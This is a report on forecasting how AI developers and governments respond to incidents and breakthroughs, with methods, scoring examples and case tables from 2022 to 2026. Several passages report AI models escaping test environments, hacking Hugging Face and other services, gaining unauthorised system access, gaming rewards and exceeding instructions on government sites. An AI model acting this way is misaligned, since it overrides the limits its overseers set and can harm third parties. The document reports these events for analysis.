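# Forecasting how rival AI developers and governments respond to incidents and breakthroughs

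## What does it mean to forecast a rival's response to an AI shock?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Beijing warned of AI's dangers but rejected US calls to slow AI development, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

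How well could someone who knew about the July break-out, but nothing that came after it, have predicted the pause or the refusal? Intelligence analysts, historians, game theorists and professional forecasters all have methods for questions like this. Comparing those methods requires a more precise question, because "how will China react?" can mean many different things.

A forecast of the response to an AI shock has to specify who is responding. The actors are AI developers and the governments of the United States and China. A developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A company and its government may respond differently. For example, on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published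 an essay calling for a global slowdown. The next day President Trump played down such calls and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Shocks

A shock is a sudden event that changes what rivals believe about AI's danger or power. Some shocks are accidents, meaning harm that nobody at the developer intended, like the July break-out. Others are misuse, as when hackers ran most of a spying campaign through Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. A capability jump can shock rivals without causing any harm. So can a rival's restraint, since competitors learn something about what a leading lab has seen when it pauses. A public warning from someone in a position to know can also be a shock. Amodei, for example, warned in his essay that without an agreement among researchers to slow down, swarms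 of AI agents might be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months.

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger vivid. An accident or a case of misuse may serve as one, but only if it changes people's beliefs. Beliefs change little if everyone expected an attack or if nobody can show that AI played a part in it.

Shocks also arrive together, which complicates forecasting. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down, the July incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's own safety rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the incident alone would have caused the pause, and perhaps nobody inside it can either.

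### Responses

A response is what a rival does within a stated time after a shock. The rival may slow down by stopping or delaying training, testing or release. It may race by moving faster, adding money or chips, or trying to hold the other side back, for instance with export controls. It may cooperate by sharing information, agreeing on limits or opening a hotline. Or it may carry on as before.

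A rival may carry on as planned after a shock, a response that is easy to overlook and hard to distinguish from racing. The leading developers were already growing fast before the summer of 2026. A company that doubles its computing power after an accident has raced only if it would otherwise have grown more slowly, and nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done.

Many responses are mixed. On 14 September a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry answered a question about Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Twelve days later China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold AI talks in November, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A forecaster whose question closed on 20 September would have seen only the refusal, but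 closing it on 30 September would have also included the step towards cooperation.

It also matters what the rival was responding to. The ministry was answering a question about Amodei's essay, not OpenAI's separate pause, and the essay paired the slowdown with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The ministry's answer therefore reveals little about how Beijing would treat a pause by an American lab with no chip controls attached.

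What a rival says can also differ from what it does. The spokesperson's remark was only a statement, and the incident channel was only a promise on the day it was announced. Officials would keep that promise by picking up the phone after an accident. Even a written commitment may be withdrawn before it matters. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

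Pauses need the same care, because almost none of them stops everything. Right after the July incident, OpenAI halted the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then let those jobs resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. A forecast that OpenAI would stop some reinforcement learning for ten days would have been right, but a forecast that it would stop training models altogether would have been wrong. Anyone who writes of a "pause" therefore ought to give its scope and length.

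### Two forecasts that people run together

Forecasting a rival's response to an AI shock means estimating the probability of a response by a certain date, given that a stated shock has happened. Forecasters call this a conditional forecast. It is separate from forecasting whether the shock will happen.

Combining the probability of a shock with the probability of a response to it hides disagreements. One analyst might think a serious AI accident next year is 60% likely, with a 10% chance that Chinese developers would slow down after it. Another might think the accident is 10% likely, with a 60% chance of a slowdown if it happens. Both would report a 6% chance of an accident followed by a Chinese slowdown. But the first would tell a government to prepare for an accident that changes little in China, while the second would tell it to have a proposal for joint limits ready.

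Labs deciding whether to pause and governments planning for a crisis need conditional forecasts most. A lab needs to know whether its competitors would also stop or use the time to catch up. Anthropic's published reasoning for dropping its commitment addressed this case, in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place. A government has to decide now whom to call and what to offer after an accident that may never happen, so it needs forecasts for several possible shocks.

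A forecast of what rivals will do if a lab pauses may not show what effect the pause would have. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions, illustrates the problem with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so their low death rate does not show what the vitamin does. Pauses have the same problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe accident. If it happens, a lab pauses with probability 90% and its rivals slow down with probability 50%, whatever the lab does. If it does not happen, the figures are 10% and 5%. Rivals then slow down in 36% of the futures where the lab pauses and 6% of those where it does not, even though the pause has no effect on them, because the accident makes both the pause and the slowdown more likely. The 36% forecast is correct, but a lab that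 pauses in order to make its rivals slow down has misread it.

Some evidence suggests that shocks and responses are worth asking about together. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts). They then asked eight superforecasters how far the answers would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the highest possible value, against 0.3% for the best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms. There were only eight forecasters, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

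Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* project judged extinction more than twice as likely if a warning shot occurs as if none does. Will Aldred, a reader commenting on a summary of the work, found this surprising. A warning shot is a sign that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimate, but it might also prompt developers and governments to act, which should lower it. The experts must have thought the second effect was small, or not thought about it much. Estimating that effect requires forecasting how rivals would respond.

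A forecast of a rival's response draws on facts about its capability (what it can do) and its intent (what it has decided or is inclined to do). For example, a developer may own enough chips for a much larger training run without having decided to start one.

### Writing a question that someone can answer

"Will China race?" is a bad question because two careful people could watch the same year unfold and disagree about the answer. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events, asks question writers to apply a test that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say for certain whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that fails, and suggests asking several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first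 place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of national economies before 2050.

A usable question about a rival names an actor, an act, the scope of the act, a date and a source that will settle the matter. "China" might mean the State Council, a ministry or a company in Hangzhou, so the author has to choose. "Race" has to become something a person could check. Here is one attempt, with a threshold chosen purely for illustration:

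> If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announces before July 1, 2027 that it has stopped all training of its most capable models for at least 30 days, will China's State Council, or a ministry under it, publish before January 1, 2028 a new programme committing at least 10 billion yuan to computing capacity for training AI models? The text on the issuing body's website settles the question, or a report by Xinhua or Reuters if the text is missing there. Provincial programmes and renewals of existing ones do not count.

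It is not very useful to ask whether Beijing will fund an AI programme by the end of the year if there is an American pause. The fixed deadline gives Beijing a year to respond to a pause announced in January but only six months to respond to one announced in June. Beijing might also have funded the programme without a pause. That is why Metaculus has forecasters answer conditional questions in pairs, once assuming the first event happens and once assuming it does not. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), users put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. A forecaster who gives the Chinese programme a 40% chance with or without an American pause expects the pause to make no difference to Beijing's decision.

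A single act does not amount to racing. For a fuller picture, forecasters would also need to ask whether Chinese developers release stronger models on schedule and whether officials use the incident channel.

Another weakness of the question is that it relies on an announcement. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, since people under pressure often use vague ones, and recommends asking about concrete actions instead. It makes an exception for formal, well-defined terms. Questions about AI training have to rely heavily on this exception, because outsiders cannot easily see a training run stop and often have only the company's statement to go on.

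Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Metaculus warns against writing questions where the combined forecast might fulfil or defeat itself. A widely read forecast that gives rivals a 5% chance of following a pause could fulfil itself, because a lab that believes the 5% figure will decide not to pause, and rivals will then have no pause to follow.

### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens, because (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

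The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. With a true chance of 10%, saying 10% gives an expected 0.09. Saying 30%, perhaps to look less foolish should the event occur, gives 0.13.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gave OpenAI's pause a 10% chance would have scored a poor 0.81, but events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, shows up only over many forecasts, and even 20 is a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 10% twenty times will see no events about 12% of the time and five or more about 4% of the time. Five events in twenty would therefore be grounds for suspicion, but three would not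 be unusual.

Calibration is not enough either. Suppose three people forecast 20 questions of the form "will this rival slow down within 90 days?", and the answer to six turns out to be yes. Ana says 30% every time. Ben splits the questions into ten that he thinks are likelier, five of which turn out to be yes, and ten that he thinks are less likely, one of which does. Carla sorts them as Ben does but sets all her probabilities too high.

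| Forecaster | Ten likelier questions (5 happen) | Ten less likely questions (1 happens) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Carla | 90% | 50% | 0.33 |

Ana's 30% matches how often the events happened overall, so she is well calibrated, but she lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Carla discriminates as well as Ben but still ranks below Ana, even though Ana never looked at the individual cases.

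Ana's figure is the base rate, how often an outcome followed in comparable past cases, so 0.21 is the score a forecaster has to beat to show real insight. The example gave her the base rate, but after a real AI shock a forecaster has to decide which past events are comparable (the reference class), and different choices give different base rates.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because they count only if their condition occurs. A June 2026 forecast of how Beijing would respond to an AI-caused blackout in an American city can't be scored unless such a blackout happens. Asking many questions about one shock provides less evidence than asking the same number about separate shocks, because rivals watch one another. If one lab's pause after an accident leads others to pause, most answers to twenty questions about how eight companies and two governments respond will be right or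 wrong together.

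## How have AI developers responded to incidents and breakthroughs?

Forecasters can estimate base rates for how AI developers respond to shocks from about four years of cases, starting with ChatGPT. In two cases, a rival sped up within weeks of a capability jump. After accidents in the summer of 2026, two developers paused parts of their work. It is much less clear whether either paused because of the other.

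### Two code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 21 December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", fearing for the company's search business. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back, partly because it might say false or offensive things. In January 2023 the Times reported that Google planned to speed up its internal reviews of whether products were fair and safe, and to reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

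This is one of the clearest cases of racing. Google had a settled policy of not releasing a chatbot and dropped it within ten weeks, so there is little doubt that it would otherwise have kept the policy.

Three years later the roles reversed, with OpenAI responding to Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to strong reviews. In a memo that soon leaked, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 1 December that improving ChatGPT was now a "code red" and that work on advertising and on shopping and health agents would have to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

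OpenAI's executives said that they had been developing GPT-5.2 for months, and the ten days between the memo and the release were too few to train a leading model. Because of the memo, OpenAI reassigned staff and may have changed the release date, but most of what Google saw OpenAI do that December was already planned.

Both episodes became public through leaks, and journalists noticed them because of the dramatic label. Nobody has compiled a matching list of strong new models that rivals looked at and ignored, so the fact that a race followed both capability jumps overstates how reliably a jump sets off a race.

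### The pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

No leading developer announced a pause after the March 2023 open letter called for one. In May Google said it was training Gemini. When it unveiled the model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Elon Musk announced an AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing the letter.

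People who score forecasts can mistake a developer's existing plans for a response to outside pressure. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A question about whether OpenAI would start training GPT-5 that spring would have resolved "no", which looks like compliance with the open letter calling for a pause. But Altman also complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance, and he gave no sign that it had changed OpenAI's plans.

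The 2023 request for a pause failed completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense at the time because models could not act as agents or deceive anyone to any great extent, so researchers would have had nothing to study with the extra time. This explanation is convenient for Amodei, who ran a competing lab in 2023 and had commercial reasons not to stop. But it fits the pauses in 2026, each of which followed a specific fault and came with a list of repairs.

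### July and August 2026

Hugging Face disclosed in mid-July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". A week later, it said it had deactivated the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack and cut off researchers' access to it.

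OpenAI's two-week pause in some reinforcement learning became public on 18 August, 28 days after that first announcement. According to Fortune, it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gave a similar account. OpenAI had made its preliminary "Critical" finding about Astra on 7 August.

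Pressure also came from inside the labs. On 28 July employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, counted 1,224 signatures. Several safety leaders had also left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

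Some people in the industry credited the staff letter with the pauses. A popular commentator known as Roon asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" in a post quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI restricted its research jobs before the letter appeared, so the letter could not have prompted that first step, but it may have contributed to the training pause that came later.

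The letter got a much faster welcome than its 2023 predecessor. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But the 2023 signatories called on labs to stop training immediately, while the 2026 statement committed the companies to nothing until someone built the tools and decided the time had come.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, committed it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July. OpenAI left many Astra jobs paused but let others continue once they met stricter security rules, so anyone who took the commitment literally would have wrongly predicted a complete stop. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and set out the safeguards required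 for its release.

The promise correctly indicated the direction of OpenAI's response but was a poor guide to its scope. It also left OpenAI a way out, because the halt would last only until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and OpenAI would decide whether they were adequate. By then the company was also rewriting the document.

Some of the slowdown continued after the pause ended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A forecaster who checks only whether training has resumed will miss this kind of added demand for computing power.

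### Did anyone pause because of a rival's accident?

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to investigate its own record, and that it paused only after the investigation found the incidents.

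During the pause, Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks shut down the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, or simulated settings, used to train them. Dey reported for Reuters that the outside tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to investigate, and Anthropic paused because of what it found. Its record suggests that it would not have paused if it had found nothing. On 14 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic still maintained that its most capable models would need no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest safety report.

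Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year, in response to internal problems rather than a rival's accident. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month because flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could check them.

Anthropic strengthened the isolation of its test environments in response to OpenAI's incident, in which a model broke out of a sealed test environment. None of Anthropic's own three incidents involved such a breakout. A forecaster who asks only about pauses would miss this effect of one lab's accident on another's security engineering.

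Anthropic's training pause was not a response to OpenAI's 18 August announcement of its own pause. Anthropic's pause lasted "several weeks" and was mostly over by 31 August, 13 days after the announcement, so it must have begun earlier. OpenAI may still have influenced Anthropic's decision, because it had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work.

Axios's headline that OpenAI had blinked first was therefore probably wrong. Anthropic had very likely already stopped part of its training without saying so. If a forecasting site had asked on 1 August whether Anthropic would pause any training that month, and had settled the question from public statements on 25 August, the official answer would have been "no", which would very likely have been false.

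Press reports can also make existing efforts look like responses to an incident. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security work as part of a security drive that began in early April, more than three months before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* listed the transfer alongside the August pauses, so readers could easily take it as a response to the accidents.

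Meta also disclosed an incident that summer, and by 18 August every major AI lab had reported one, according to Axios. But on 2 September Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a training pause, which leaves Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers without a publicly known pause in the six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. They may have continued training, or they may have paused without announcing it, as Anthropic did for most of August.

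The base rate of pausing after an accident depends on which labs are counted. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic gives two pauses from two labs with accidents. If "every major lab" means those two plus Google, Meta and xAI, the rate of publicly known pauses falls to two in five, though unannounced pauses could raise it.

It also means that the summer's events did not cleanly test the question. That would take a lab that had seen a rival's accident and found no problems of its own, and by mid-August no major lab was in that position.

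### Agreement in words

Amodei published an essay on 12 September, 53 days after OpenAI's disclosure. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought every leading developer should act as though the incident had been its own.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Musk's company SpaceX had been increasing its spending on AI (Isaac, 2026). Supporting the essay did not require SpaceX to change that, since Amodei had written that pacing "does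 not mean halting model training" and that agreed limits between companies would need government support.

In the one binding part of the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He also called on governments to require the same of other labs. On 16 November, 65 days later, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

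OpenAI's November pilot is the best candidate in the record for a lab matching a rival's restraint. It came about as long after Anthropic's commitment as a response would be expected to, and the two measures are nearly the same. But OpenAI was already working with two outside groups in July, when it asked METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. METR was also one of the four groups in the pilot, so OpenAI might have extended that arrangement even if Anthropic had made no commitment.

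On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The lawsuit gives labs a reason to avoid saying that they paused because a rival did, since that would help the plaintiffs. Attributing a pause to their own accident is legally safer. Labs' stated reasons for pausing are therefore weaker evidence of their motives after September than before it, although Anthropic was already careful in August to call for a "lawful" mechanism.

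### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet, which its controls should have prevented. The company stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was a much broader stop than the one in August.

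OpenAI's pause was also short. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company decided to halt hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. OpenAI resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted eleven days from the accident, but only about six at full scope if Condon's timing is right.

Sources connect the pause with different incidents. Condon connected it with that Friday's disclosure that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The passages that IANS quoted from OpenAI's own report connect it with the agent that reached the internet on 20 September. Confusing the two would not affect a count of labs that paused after their own accidents, since both incidents were OpenAI's. It would make a forecast of which kinds of accident lead to a pause less accurate, because the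 September incident exposed a failure of containment, while the summer one involved agents gathering and reposting information that was already public.

OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. If it does, later pauses will be weaker evidence of alarm, because a company that stops every few weeks to fix its controls is following a routine. Rivals may stop treating each pause as a shock.

By November, OpenAI's monitoring covered all internal uses of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

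### Proposals for joint limits

On 30 November, OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would move as confidence in safety grew, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the plan did not specify the exact threshold or how a lab would pass the first check. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to track progress, and decided to publish its own scores over time.

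Anthropic responded within four days. Co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work together. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's reply is the clearest example so far of one lab answering another's offer. Anthropic cooperated by sharing data it could have kept private, but it disputed the measure on which the proposed limits partly depended. Neither company slowed down as a result, at least in those four days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, had asked for a higher standard in September, with predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

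### The cases side by side

Delays in the table are counted from the day the shock became public, except that those for the September accident are counted from the accident and those for the Astra finding from OpenAI's internal judgement.

| Shock | Who responded | Response and scope | Delay | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Google | Raced: "code red", faster reviews, Bard | 21 days to the reported code red, 68 to Bard | No |
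| Open letter, 22 Mar 2023 | Leading labs | Carried on, no announced pause | None | Nothing to reverse |
| Gemini 3, 18 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | Raced: staff moved to ChatGPT, other products delayed | 13 days | Not known |
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | OpenAI | Slowed: some research jobs, then some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Jobs at once, training pause announced after 28 days | Mostly, but largest run still on hold on 18 Aug |
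| The same breach | Anthropic | Searched its own records, strengthened test environments | 9 days to disclosing its own incidents | No |
| Staff letter, 28 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Endorsed it | Hours | No |
| Anthropic's own incidents, 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Slowed: cyber tests and higher-risk training | Announced after 32 days | Mostly, by 31 Aug |
| Astra possibly "Critical", 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Slowed: many Astra jobs on hold | Announced within 11 days | Release safeguards set out on 1 Sept |
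| Amodei's essay, 12 Sept 2026 | Altman, Musk, Hassabis | Agreed in public | Same day | No |
| The same essay | OpenAI | Possibly matched it: pilot with outside evaluators | 65 days | No |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet, 20 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Slowed: all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | About 5 days to the full pause | Yes, on 1 Oct |
| OpenAI's proposal for limits, 30 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Mixed: shared figures, disputed the measure | 4 days | Too early to tell |

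The table has twelve rows but far fewer independent cases, because most of the rows from July to November 2026 trace back to the Hugging Face breach. The breach prompted Anthropic's search, came a week before the staff letter, and was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for his essay. Without it, much of the table might be empty.

The most encouraging pattern is that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after each of their own serious accidents in 2026, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Three cases are weak evidence that they will keep doing so. Even if the accidents had been independent, a lab with only a 37% chance of pausing each time would pause after all three about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because the accidents were not independent and the two companies were chosen after they were known to have paused.

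The evidence on the scope of pauses is more consistent. Every pause covered only part of a developer's work on AI models, and every training pause whose length is known lasted weeks or less. These cases give some support to a forecast that a lab will stop some high-risk training for under two months after a serious accident of its own, but none to a forecast that it will stop all training for six months.

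There is almost no evidence on the question that matters most to a lab deciding whether to pause, which is whether its rivals would follow. No developer is known to have stopped training purely because a competitor had an accident or paused, but by mid-August every major lab had an accident of its own to deal with. Developers' actions through early December 2026 don't show whether the chance that a rival with no accident of its own would follow a pause is closer to 5% or 30%.

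## How have governments responded to AI shocks?

The labs that paused in 2026 did so within weeks of their own accidents. It is harder to tell whether a government is responding to a shock. Officials comment within days but may not act for months, and by then a tariff dispute or a planned summit is often an equally plausible reason for the action.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests at a small fraction of the price, and anyone could download it. Investors did not react until 27 January, when Nvidia, which designs most of the chips behind leading AI models, lost about $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history.

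Two of President Trump's actions that week came after R1's release but were not responses to it. On 21 January he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres that they had been preparing for months. On 23 January he signed an order telling officials to write an AI action plan. He had campaigned on scrapping his predecessor's AI rules and took office on the day R1 was released.

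On 27 January Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also a positive development because it suggested that companies could get the same results for less money. By the end of the month the Navy and NASA had told staff not to use DeepSeek's products, and Texas had banned them from state devices. These measures were quick and easy to adopt, but they did nothing to slow DeepSeek's research.

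The expensive measure came on 9 April, 79 days after R1's release, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Officials had reportedly discussed restricting the H20 within days of the market panic, so R1 probably played a part. But Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day, and the trade war was reason enough to restrict chips without R1.

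The restriction did not last. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). A forecaster would have been right to predict that Washington would tighten chip exports within 90 days of R1, but wrong to predict that the rules would be tighter a year later.

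American labs responded to R1 partly by speeding up and partly by continuing with existing plans. Sam Altman promised on 27 January that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later the company released o3-mini, but it had already announced in December that the model would arrive by the end of January. A clearer change came in August 2025, when OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had conceded shortly after R1 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

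Nvidia's shares fell as investors in effect bet that labs would now need fewer chips. Within ten days, Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, well above their 2024 levels. Both had already been raising their spending, so R1 may not have caused the increases, but it did not make them cut back.

For Beijing, R1 was a success by a Chinese company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release and another with President Xi Jinping on 17 February. In March the government promised to support the wide use of large AI models and announced a state-backed venture fund that it hoped would attract about a trillion yuan. In August it published a detailed plan for spreading AI through the economy under the slogan "AI Plus", which it had adopted in March 2024. Most of this looks like the government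 continuing an existing policy with more confidence.

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused to. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Within a month of R1's release, Beijing had celebrated a national champion and signed a cooperative declaration. It did both again in September 2026.

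### Washington's voluntary framework and its compulsory one

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any intention of creating a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

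This is the strongest evidence that the Trump administration will sometimes slow an American developer down, although none of it was a response to the Hugging Face breach, which became public in July. A forecast based on the administration's speeches, which were mostly about beating China, would have given a forced withdrawal a very low probability. But the Commerce Department stopped only the sale of two finished models, and a company can keep training new models while it waits for permission to sell the old ones.

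Outsiders also know little about how officials use these powers. The Information reported that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. If officials have quietly asked other labs to hold models back, any base rate built from public cases is too low.

In September, when the argument turned from releases to a general slowdown, the administration and its allies in Congress were nearly unanimous in opposing one. Trump played down the calls on 13 September. Two days later Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said that labs should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026) reported Johnson's and Bessent's remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*,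 an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

A few legislators also proposed a "kill switch" law, which would create a legal power or duty to shut AI systems down. Most bills in Congress never become law, so forecasters would do better to treat this one as evidence of what its sponsors want until it passes at least one chamber.

The June withdrawal and the September speeches are consistent if officials distinguish between checking a particular model and limiting the whole industry. A question such as "Will the US government restrict frontier AI in 2026?" covers both, so two well-informed people could give opposite answers.

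### Beijing's refusal

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, and by Monday two Chinese ministries had rejected it. The foreign ministry complained about "fearmongering". The commerce ministry went further and took the essay as evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

As Stan pointed out, China's commerce ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy, although Trump had already dismissed the idea. Beijing lost nothing by turning down an offer that Washington had not made and did not want to make. A real offer from the American government, with limits on both sides, would have been much more awkward to refuse.

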